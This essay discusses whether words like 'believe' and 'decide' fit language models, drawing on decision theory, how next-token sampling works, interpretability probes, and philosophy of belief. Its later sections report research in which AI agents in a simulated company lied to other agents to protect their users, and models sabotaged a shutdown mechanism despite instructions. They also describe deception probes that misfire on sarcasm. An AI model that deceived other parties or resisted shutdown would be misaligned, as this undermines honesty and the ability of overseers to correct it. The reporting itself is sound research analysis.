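# Belief and Decision as Terms for Describing Language Models

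## Belief, decision and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Programs built around such networks answer questions, write software and run searches, and their builders and users describe what they do in words made for people. The sentence "The model believed the file was missing and decided to search for it" would be unremarkable in most bug reports. Both verbs come from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether they fit a language model depends on what they imply when applied to a person and on how the model produces an answer.

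### What the verbs imply about a person

To say that a colleague believed the file was missing is to say that she took it to be missing. This is the core of the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Belief in this sense requires neither reflection nor doubt. People believe that they have heads, or that there is a mug on the desk, mostly without thinking about it.

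The belief has typical causes and effects. Looking into an empty folder would normally produce it, as would inferring it from other things she believed. If someone asked her, she would normally say that the file was missing. But no particular action follows from the belief alone. She searches because she also wants the file and thinks a search might turn it up. Similarly, in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one.

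Belief also has a standard of correctness. If the colleague believed the file was missing but it was in the folder all along, she made a mistake. If she had only wished it were missing, she would be disappointed but not mistaken. And if she saw the file on her screen and still believed it was missing, she would be handling the evidence badly.

"Decided" implies that she had options. She could have searched, restored a backup, asked someone or given up. Most philosophers who write about practical decisions take them to be acts of forming an intention, so a decision is distinct from the deliberation before it. Her decision ends the deliberation by settling what to do, and she turns to how to search.

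### The decision-theoretic sense

Decision theorists mean less by both words but define them more exactly. Instead of plain belief, they use credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They often determine this number by betting. Suppose a ticket is worth a dollar if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. A person's whole opinion on some matter is then a probability distribution, which assigns a credence to each possible state of the world so that the credences add up to 1.

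High credence in a claim does not always amount to belief in the everyday sense. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such cases have led some philosophers to ask whether credence and belief are distinct attitudes.

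A decision, in this theory, is an act chosen in the light of a probability distribution and a set of payoffs, or utilities. The rule is to choose the act *A* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *P_A(o)* is the probability of the outcome if one does *A*, and *U(o)* is how much one values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who assigns rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

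If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference and the credence stay the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Taking the umbrella is now better only if the credence in rain is above two thirds, whereas the original threshold was one half. An onlooker who sees the walker set out without an umbrella therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the walker thought rain unlikely or did not much mind getting wet. Anyone who wants to infer a belief from a choice has to know or assume something about the utilities.

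The formula ranks acts, and a chooser satisfies it by picking the top one, however the pick came about and with no inner act of settling the question required. This makes the decision-theoretic sense attractive to people who study machines. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that an observer infers from some of a model's outputs, and they test whether that number predicts the others. They argue that this matters in practice because evaluators want to measure deception, which is defined relative to what the model believes.

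### From a question to the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain how a language model produces an answer. They trace the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" through the system, starting at the chat window.

A program first joins the question to a system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's role and tone. It then cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a 12-word German title by Einstein comes to 27 tokens. Each token has an index number, and the network replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that is a first approximation to the token's meaning.

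These lists pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer revises the list at every position by mixing in information from other positions, weighted by relevance. For example, in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", the network has to connect "it" with "class" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, defines an activation vector as the state of the network at one layer and one position. The network computes new activations for each text, while its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same for every user.

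After its last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the probabilities for the next token after "So long and thanks for" include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

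Before this conversion the operator can adjust a setting, the temperature *T*. The formula, as in the lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, divides each score *s(w)* by *T*:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 moves it towards the rare ones. If the four words above were the entire vocabulary, the effect would be this:

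| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The program then samples a token, using a random number to pick one according to the probabilities, so at *T* = 1 it picks "all" 44 times in 100. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to cover a set share of the probability, such as 90 percent. The Washington slides compare how the three methods continue "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with the capital of France, nucleus sampling with the city's stunning architecture, and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel". The example is exaggerated, but it shows why operators exclude very unlikely tokens.

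The random draw happens outside the network. Given the same text, the network in principle computes the same probabilities every time, so when two users get different answers to the same question, the difference comes from the draw.

The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text as input. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. If the draw had picked "your" instead of "all", the next probabilities would have been different, and perhaps everything after them too. The loop stops when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

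These probabilities are hard to read as credences about the answer, because they also depend on how the answer is worded. For the Darwin question, Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles" to be a likely first token, or perhaps "The". A model that splits its probability evenly between the two may give the same answer either way, "Charles Darwin" or "The author was Charles Darwin". In that case the split reflects two ways of starting a sentence, not doubt about who wrote the book.

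### Training, written reasoning and tools

The weights get their values in stages. In pretraining, developers run the network on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request to explain the theory of gravity.

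Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses where a judge preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. The preferred response is not always true. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred answer includes the false claim that Americans use that word for all processed food in bottles.

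After training, a prompt can still change what a model does without changing its weights. Examples in the prompt can get a model to perform a new task. This effect, called in-context learning, disappears when the conversation ends. For this reason, it often helps to speak of an instance, meaning the weights together with one text in the context window.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. People often describe it as the model's reasoning. Current models produce one by default on hard problems. The model generates it like any other text, by sampling one token at a time. Each token is added to the input, so the written steps can affect the answer.

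A tool call is output that a surrounding program treats as a command. The model generates something like Search[Apple Remote], and the program runs the search and adds the result to the context as text. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a record from ReAct, a 2023 design that alternates written thoughts, actions and observations. In it, the model is asked which device, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model searched for the remote, found that the program was Front Row, and searched for that. The search tool found no page with that title and returned a list of similar ones. The model then wrote, "Front Row is not found. I need to search Front Row (software)". The next search succeeded, and the model answered that the keyboard's function keys could also control Front Row.

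This case is nearly the same as the missing-file example. The thought and the search command are both sequences of tokens, and the model produced both by repeatedly scoring possible next tokens and drawing one. Most people reading the record would still say that the model believed the page was missing and decided to try another title.

Predicting tokens does not by itself rule out the verbs "believe" and "decide". Jurafsky and Martin remark that answering, following instructions and training are all "just predicting tokens". Millière and Buckner warn against a larger inference, which they call the "redescription fallacy": that because developers pretrain models to predict the next token, the models do nothing else and cannot reason. This inference overlooks post-training, which optimises for other things, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the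 system does. Jurafsky and Martin's remark is compatible with this warning because it accurately describes the input and output at each step but leaves open what the network computes in between. Researchers have to examine the network to find that out.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's activations. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun "cabinet". A researcher can collect activations from many sentences, train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about number.

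A model's activations may contain information that the model does not use. Slides for the course CS221M include an analogy in which a classifier uses the number of assignments students turn in to predict who passes the final exam. The professor could not learn from this what to change so that more of them pass. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter it. When they erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been relying on that information.

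Steering is an intervention in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations and observes how the output changes. A simple way to compute the vector is to average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

Grammatical number is easy to look for in a model because everyone agrees on what it is. "The model believes that the page is missing" is harder to test, because one must first say what would count as finding the belief. It might be a pattern in the activations, or a probability over latent concepts (unobserved variables, such as a task or topic, that would explain the prompt) that each new piece of text updates. It might be the written sentence "Front Row is not found". Or it might be only a regularity in the system's behaviour as a whole that makes it useful to treat the system as a rational agent, a strategy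 that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. "Decided" could refer to the computation that made a second search likely, the random draw that picked the words, or the command that the program carried out. It is also unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder list the base model, the single instance, and the persona, a consistent character that the output follows. It is therefore an open question which part of this process, if any, the two words should name.

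## When mental words are useful shorthand and when they mislead

"The model believed the page was missing and decided to try another title" is a short sentence, and anyone who reads it can guess what the model will do next. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, defended such sentences for that reason. Jessica Hullman's *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026) reports his 1983 view that anthropomorphism, the description of nonhuman things in human terms, is justified where it expresses something that "cannot as conveniently be said" in other terms. McCarthy thought that mental terms help people understand what a machine will do, how their own actions will affect it and how to design it. He also thought that people have to say a machine "is trying" to reach a goal when it may do something that nobody foresaw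 but that makes sense afterwards in relation to that goal.

People often know how much to read into a mental word such as "wants". Hullman gives the example "The dog wants to go out", which means that the dog is trying to get outside. Nobody takes it to mean that the dog has views about its own wants.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Daniel Dennett gives a more systematic account of the same practice. In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) explains it as a choice between three ways of predicting what a system will do.

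Someone who takes the physical stance treats the system as a mechanism and works out its next state from the laws of physics. This is possible in principle for any system, but in practice only for fairly simple ones. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what its makers built it to do. For example, a person can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven even if they don't know whether it contains springs or a chip.

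The intentional stance takes more steps. The observer uses the system's needs, its history and what it can perceive to work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act rationally on them. For example, the observer expects a dehydrated animal that can see a pond to walk to it, unless the animal also believes that a predator is waiting there.

Dennett says an observer should take the intentional stance only if it gives predictive power that the other stances cannot feasibly give, and should not attribute beliefs and desires with richer contents than the predictions need. Together with McCarthy's point about convenience, this gives a test for using a mental word. The word should make behaviour easier to predict and imply no more than the prediction requires.

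Dennett holds that a system really is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and that there is nothing more to find out about whether it has beliefs. This position is a form of interpretationism, one of several accounts of belief that a language model might satisfy. One can use predictive success to test whether mental words are useful without accepting Dennett's view of belief.

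### A thermostat, a chess program and an agent

Mental words add almost nothing to a description of a thermostat. It switches the heating on below the set temperature and off above it, and anyone who knows this can predict all of its behaviour. Dennett allows that it may be useful to treat it as a very simple intentional system, which wants to keep something in a certain state and acts when it believes the state is wrong. But these beliefs cannot be about rooms or boilers, because the device cannot tell a room from anything else and would work the same way in a fish tank.

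Mental words can help a chess program's opponent predict its moves. The opponent cannot calculate the states of the program's circuits, and knowing that it was designed to win is only enough to predict that it will play well. To predict a particular move, the opponent has to ask whether the program wants to capture a bishop, or believes that its opponent will refuse to trade a queen for a knight. The programmer can instead run a second copy of the program and see what it plays. If she knows that it looks only six moves ahead, she can also predict blunders that a rational player would avoid. How much a mental word adds therefore depends on what else the person using it knows and can do.

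Frankish argues that users of a language model are in the position of someone playing against a chess computer. They can predict from its design that it will give a suitable reply, but not which reply. He gives the example of a model trained on a language that the observer cannot read. The observer could still predict that its replies would fit the questions, but nothing more specific. In a short trial, Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. Its first answer was that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and its second was that he had not been in Rome on his wedding day. Someone who had attributed to it the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv would have predicted the second answer.

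This does not quite show that an observer needs to attribute a belief to the program. To predict the answer about Rome, the observer has to understand the question and know that nobody is in two cities at once. But the observer could then reason, without attributing any belief to the program, that texts which put a man in Berdychiv on a certain day seldom put him in Rome as well.

The mental word is harder to do without when describing agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. The search for Front Row is still an easy case, because the model wrote down the title it would search for next, and a reader could predict the search by copying that title. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case where the prompt did not state what the agents went on to pursue. In a simulated company, each of four employees had a personal agent with access to the employee's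 messages and calendar. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to divide two tasks between them. One task meant working with Bob, and both women had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid him because of repeated harassment. Their agents were instructed to handle the staffing and to keep private matters private. Another agent, which chaired the discussion, kept asking for concrete reasons.

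Someone who looked only at the instruction to staff the tasks would expect Alice's agent to accept the task with Bob, for which Alice was better prepared. Someone who treated the agent as wanting to spare Alice from working with Bob, and as believing that her reason for avoiding him was confidential, would expect it to claim the other task and give a different reason. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 135 tried to avoid the task with Bob, and 107 of those gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as the real one.

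The plainer rule that agents act on the preferences they find in their user's messages would have predicted much of this too. That rule refers to what Alice wants but leaves open whether the agent wants anything. The case for the mental word is stronger when an observer has to predict a whole run. Taraz and colleagues argue that inferring an agent's goal from the first half of a run lets an observer forecast the second half far better. They say that this usually held in their experiments, but the appendix containing the argument gives no figures for forecasts with and without the goal. Other studies do measure this kind of predictive success. Even a successful forecast would justify only a modest description, such as "it is trying to keep Alice off Bob's task", which helps to predict the next message. Adding "it cares about Alice" would not improve the prediction.

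### What the shorthand can hide

The test concerns the behaviour of a whole system, but programmers also use mental words for a system's parts. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to this habit in 1976. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recounts his criticism of programs and data structures with names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Naming a component UNDERSTAND makes a program look as if it understands, although its author has not shown that it does. McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled. He suggested giving the component a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

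Renaming the box doesn't change what the program does, so the old name cannot have been evidence about it. Likewise, some current models have a setting called "enable thinking" that makes them write longer responses, and they would write the same responses if it were called G0034. An attribution made from the intentional stance rests on what the system does, not on what its parts are called. McDermott's complaint therefore applies to the sentence about the missing page only if the speaker's sole ground for it is that the software stored some text in a field called "thoughts".

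In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) raises a different problem. He thinks the word "belief" belongs naturally to situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, then report back. A simple chatbot can talk about pots but cannot check that one.

Shanahan ranks systems by how well the word "belief" fits them, and the higher a system ranks, the fewer caveats the word needs. The bare model, which is the network without the programs around it, ranks lowest. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so he finds it misleading to say it has beliefs, though he accepts that it encodes knowledge. A chatbot ranks next because it at least exhibits behavior. It is followed by systems that take in images, then systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally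 systems that control a robot or an avatar.

When Shanahan writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that it is not always appropriate to use the word for a model, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He is asking how people should use a word, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, not what models are in some ultimate sense. Some readers took an earlier paper of his to mean that a language model is just a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs, but he rejects this reading. He does not object to casual use. "ChatGPT thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" is easier to say than a sentence about weights and strings, and it helps a listener make sense of what the program outputs next.

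Shanahan and Dennett can agree about the casual sentence, but they differ over when the word applies without reservation. Dennett requires only that the attribution predict behavior well, while Shanahan also considers whether the system can check its words against the world. Many systems in use today can do some of this checking. For example, the model that looked for Front Row changed its query after a search failed. On a small scale, this resembles going to look at the pot, although the search returned more text.

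Frankish deliberately adopts Dennett's theory, the one most favourable to language models, and asks which mental states they have under it. In Hullman's summary, he attributes to them a single desire, which is to play the communication game of humanlike chat that developers trained them to play. This desire is enough to make all the predictions that the intentional stance offers. Adding another, such as a desire to inform people about Balzac, would break Dennett's rule against attributing richer contents than the predictions need. Hullman applies this to a developer that gave a retired model its own blog because the model had asked for one. If the model is playing a conversational part, we should expect it to produce such requests, so the request is no evidence of a further wish.

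Frankish answers the objection that people might also be playing a chat game by arguing that their other behaviour backs up what they say. Someone who says a bridge is safe and then walks across it shows a commitment that the words alone would not. A chatbot's statements have no such support, because producing statements is all it does.

This is a good argument about the chatbots of 2024, but agents do more than chat, and some of their actions can agree or conflict with what they write. The agents in the staffing experiment could arrange meetings and update assignments as well as post messages. Frankish could still say that their only desire was to play the part of a loyal assistant, and that everything else followed from that. For most of a run, that description and "it wants to keep Alice away from Bob" predict the same messages. Their predictions would differ if someone gave the model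 a new part in the middle of the run. The assistant's aims should then disappear, whereas a desire of the model's own should still have some effect on what it does next.

### Words with a technical and an everyday meaning

McDermott was writing for colleagues who could examine how the systems worked. According to LaCroix and colleagues, mental words for machines circulated mostly among experts until the 1990s, and the experts knew roughly where the comparison stopped. Now the same words reach investors, journalists, legislators and hundreds of millions of users. This can lead to what LaCroix and colleagues named "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can fall back on the definition if anyone objects.

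One of their examples is "chain of thought". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to a model's final output. They left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", and put the word in quotation marks. But they titled the paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". Technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 then presented the method as a source of better reasoning capabilities, which in practice meant higher scores on standard tests. Researchers can tell a critic who asks whether the model reasons that the term refers only to intermediate text, but most readers will never raise the question.

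LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity of mental words strategic because its effects are foreseeable and it attracts funding and press attention, even when no one plans it and every speaker is sincere. For the same reason, they think that quotation marks and disclaimers do not excuse it. They do not object to every metaphor. Psychologists' work on reinforcement in animals inspired learning algorithms, which neuroscientists later used to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. Researchers used the words "reward" and "learning" for both brains and programs without concluding that the two were the same kind of thing.

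Much of this case depends on what readers conclude from the words. LaCroix and colleagues support the case with headlines and product descriptions, which show how people write about AI but are only indirect evidence of what readers conclude. Two groups have tested readers directly.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote a humanlike and a plain version of a short pitch for each of 16 invented products, such as a legal adviser and a skin-diagnosis app. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described in humanlike wording and the other in plain wording. Each participant was asked which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better results, or both questions in turn. Participants chose the humanlike version 51 percent of the time on each question, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even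 split.

One group of pitches in the experiment used verbs of thought such as "know", "believe" and "decide". In the first round, participants preferred these versions for personal trust 56.5 percent of the time, clearly above chance. In the second round, the researchers used the verbs of thought for other products, and the share fell to 49.8 percent. Recommendation systems and personal assistants, which had done well in the first round, again did somewhat better in humanlike wording, this time with verbs of action such as "choose" and "monitor", so the kind of product seems to have mattered more than the verbs.

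*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and asked about opinions instead of trust. Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Half of the main packets were about language models and half were about recommendation systems, and each came in two versions. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

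They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the last. The measures included who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. The evidence was weaker for the packets about language models alone, where the data favoured no difference on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI will match human teachers.

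Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After a single reading session, they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. A text's claims about AI affected readers' opinions far more than its use of mental verbs did.

These results weaken the claim that a mental verb in an article promptly misleads the reader, but such verbs could still mislead in other ways. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over years might have an effect that one session does not. Neither experiment tested people talking to a chatbot that wrote "I understand" about their own lives. In Hullman's example of this kind of harm, a suicidal person talks to a model that writes as though it fully understands the situation, and the person assumes that it does. The experiments also did not test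 researchers, who use these words to choose what to study.

### How a label becomes a claim

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, tried to measure how common humanlike descriptions are in research. Their software removes the system's name from a sentence and uses a small language model to check whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if this is true of at least one sentence. By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts in a large archive of computational linguistics rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. For computer science abstracts that mention language models, they report a rise from just over 40 percent to 48 percent during 2023 and 2024, but the accompanying chart only goes up to 30 percent, so the level of the trend is less clear than its direction.

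They are mainly interested in the words as signs of five assumptions behind the research. Researchers assume that methods that suit humans also suit models, that a safe model has to reason about human values, that tests made for humans measure a model's abilities, that humanlike behaviour comes from humanlike intentions, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person.

Mental words can lead researchers to overlook methods and tests that have no close human counterpart. People who think of reasoning as something done in words will try to improve a model by having it write more steps. Shibo Hao and colleagues instead took the list of numbers that the network had computed at its last position and fed it back in as the next input, without converting it into a word. A person solving a problem on paper does nothing closely comparable. Similarly, someone writing an exam for humans has no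 reason to check whether a candidate does worse when a familiar task is worded unusually, but this is an obvious weakness to look for in a system trained to predict text.

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both human analogies and alternatives to them, and they credit the analogies with successes such as chain-of-thought prompting. Their evidence shows that the alternatives can work, but not that mental vocabulary kept anyone from finding them. The researchers who found them worked in the same field and used the same vocabulary.

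The risk that mental words mislead is easier to trace within a single study. In *Position*, a paper on the evidence needed in safety research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They find that most of these studies have the same four stages: researchers name the behaviour they are looking for, build prompts or scenarios to capture it, run experiments that elicit and measure it, and explain what caused it.

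In one series of experiments, some models sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Researchers may start by using "self-preservation" as a label for this sabotage and end up giving it as the reason for the sabotage. That change is justified only if the experiments ruled out other reasons. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. This explanation and self-preservation lead to different predictions. If a model resists only because shutdown would interrupt its work, it should stop resisting once the prompt clearly puts shutdown first.

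Some deception benchmarks ask a model to play a role and then count its false statements, which makes deception hard to tell apart from following instructions. Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in a model's activations. They ran the probes on text that contained falsehoods but no attempt to mislead, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's mistaken views and a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. They had apparently learned to recognise what tends to accompany deception in text, such as falsehood or a villainous tone, so the training data did not support calling them "deception detectors".

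Measuring misalignment also adds uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues had language-model judges score one fixed set of model responses for misalignment. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on how the researchers treated scores at the threshold.

They propose that researchers specify which of three kinds of claim they are making. A behavioural claim is about how often a model produces a certain output in a certain setting. A functional claim is about the output's further effects, such as misleading people. A causal claim is about why the model produces the output, and testing it requires an intervention. Their example of how to support a causal claim is a study in which researchers found a direction in the activations of several models that seemed to control refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their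 scores on general tests barely changed. They think papers that use mental terms usually have behavioural evidence, but readers usually take them to be making causal claims.

Defenders of the shorthand could reply that precise definitions slow research down, and that policymakers quickly grasp what is at stake when they read a word like "deception". Gupta and colleagues grant both points. They would keep such words but have each study define them. For example, a study could count a false statement as deception if it increases the model's reward and the model has access to the correct information. The researchers also accept that behavioural evidence can be enough to act on when the possible harm is large, but they object to describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled.

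### Replacing the words or defining them

Avoiding mental words altogether can make research on language models harder to discuss. Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (January 2026) satirizes this problem. A speaker who wants to present a study of medical decisions by language models mentions the models' "beliefs", and the audience objects. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", but the audience objects that "subjective" implies experience. They also reject "belief-like representation", "risk" because it suggests feelings, and "representation" because it might imply intent. The speaker ends up using "states" but runs out of time before presenting the results.

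The joke implies that any substitute that still conveys what the study is about will carry some of the same associations. The objections also assume that human beliefs are a clear standard, but the beliefs people report vary with how they are asked and often fail to explain their decisions. In the comments, Hullman adds that she does not endorse casual use of the word. She sees a dilemma, though, because "beliefs" is the conventional name in decision theory for the probability distribution that researchers elicit from an agent, and nobody objects to it when the agent is an idealised one in a theorem. One commenter replied that the substitutes cause technical problems for specialists, while "belief" encourages everyone else to think of the model as a person.

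Hullman's view in her May post is closer to that commenter's. She writes that words like "learning" were obviously aspirational when models worked badly, but that it is now hard to tell whether someone who says a model "reasons" is making a convenient prediction, a scientific claim or a sales pitch. People also fail to notice when they slip from talking as if a program had a mind to assuming that it has one. She suggests "so-called reasoning", or even "fake thinking trace", for the text a model writes before its answer.

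The two posts are mostly about different words, so there is little conflict between one mocking substitute words and the other proposing some. Decision theory already defines "belief", and readers who accept that definition can ask whether the model's probabilities behave as it requires. But people began calling the text before a model's answer "reasoning" before anyone had shown how that text relates to the way the model arrives at its answer, and a word like "so-called" marks that missing evidence.

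Taraz and colleagues keep the mental word "deceptive" and define it. They know the objection that a folk-psychological label does not establish the mental state it names, and they state that they make no claim about such states. They count an agent as deceptive if it systematically attempts to make another agent believe something false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They apply this definition by using a judge model to flag statements that contradict something the agent had already read. For instance, Alice had written to a colleague that she was underprepared for the task without Bob. If her agent later argued that she was ready to deliver it, the judge would record a false claim, and anyone with the transcript could check the verdict.

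This meets most of what Gupta and colleagues ask for, as long as readers take the result as a finding about behaviour. The definition describes deception as an attempt to make another agent believe something false, but it leaves "believe" undefined. The other agents in the experiment were also language models, so anyone applying the definition strictly still has to say what it would mean for one of those models to believe that Alice was ready.

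## Definitions of belief that a language model could meet

Suppose a user asks a language model what shape the Earth is, and it answers that it is round. The user then asks it to play a character who thinks the Earth is flat, and the model writes that the horizon looks level from every beach and that the photographs from space are fakes. The model might now believe that the Earth is flat, still believe that it is round, or never have believed anything. The staffing experiment did not settle this question either.

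Philosophers defined belief in several ways long before language models existed. These definitions differ mainly in what an investigator has to examine, and only some of them let the investigator settle the flat-Earth case from the conversation alone.

### Dispositions and belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in the brain produces these dispositions, but someone with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted. Likewise, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of a friend who buys a pair. Schwitzgebel's view, which he calls superficialism, is that anyone who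 has this pattern of dispositions robustly, across many situations, has the belief, whatever produces the pattern.

The dispositions hold only when nothing interferes. The believer may keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of a new plaid pair, wear plaid to put off a suitor, or act like a lover of plaid to prepare for a role, all without having changed his mind.

Feeling revolted is a conscious experience, and Schwitzgebel thinks that such experiences are part of what people care about when they ask what someone believes. A system without any would be at best an in-between case of a believer. But he expects experts to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, and meanwhile people will need to talk about what these systems are likely to do. He therefore defines belief*, which carries no commitment to consciousness. A language model believes* a claim P if it roughly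 meets five conditions:

1. It consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P, or text that would be an admission of ignorance if a person wrote it.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
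5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Anyone who can talk to a model can test whether its answer is stable by asking the question in several ways, asking other questions that depend on the answer, and trying to talk the model out of it. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought it was probably wrong to say the model had a belief* about this, though models of that time already answered very consistently that Paris is the capital of France. The same test works on newer models.

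Schwitzgebel leaves the conditions vague because he thinks an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose someone moves a patient's pills to a different drawer while a nursing robot is out of the room. If the robot later goes to the original drawer, saying "it believes* the pills are there" explains why it went there.

Some philosophers object that defining belief by dispositions is unscientific, because a theory of belief should describe the mechanisms behind the dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that such a theory would describe the mechanisms of humans or mammals, and would exclude aliens and machines over a detail. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who react to plaid dungarees in exactly the same way but whose minds have different architectures. If "belief" named only Trina's state, people would soon want another word for what the two have in common,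 and that word would be more useful. This is a good argument about what the word is for, but the mechanisms are still relevant as evidence. Two systems that have given the same answer to every question so far may still differ on the next one, and knowing how they work would help to predict that.

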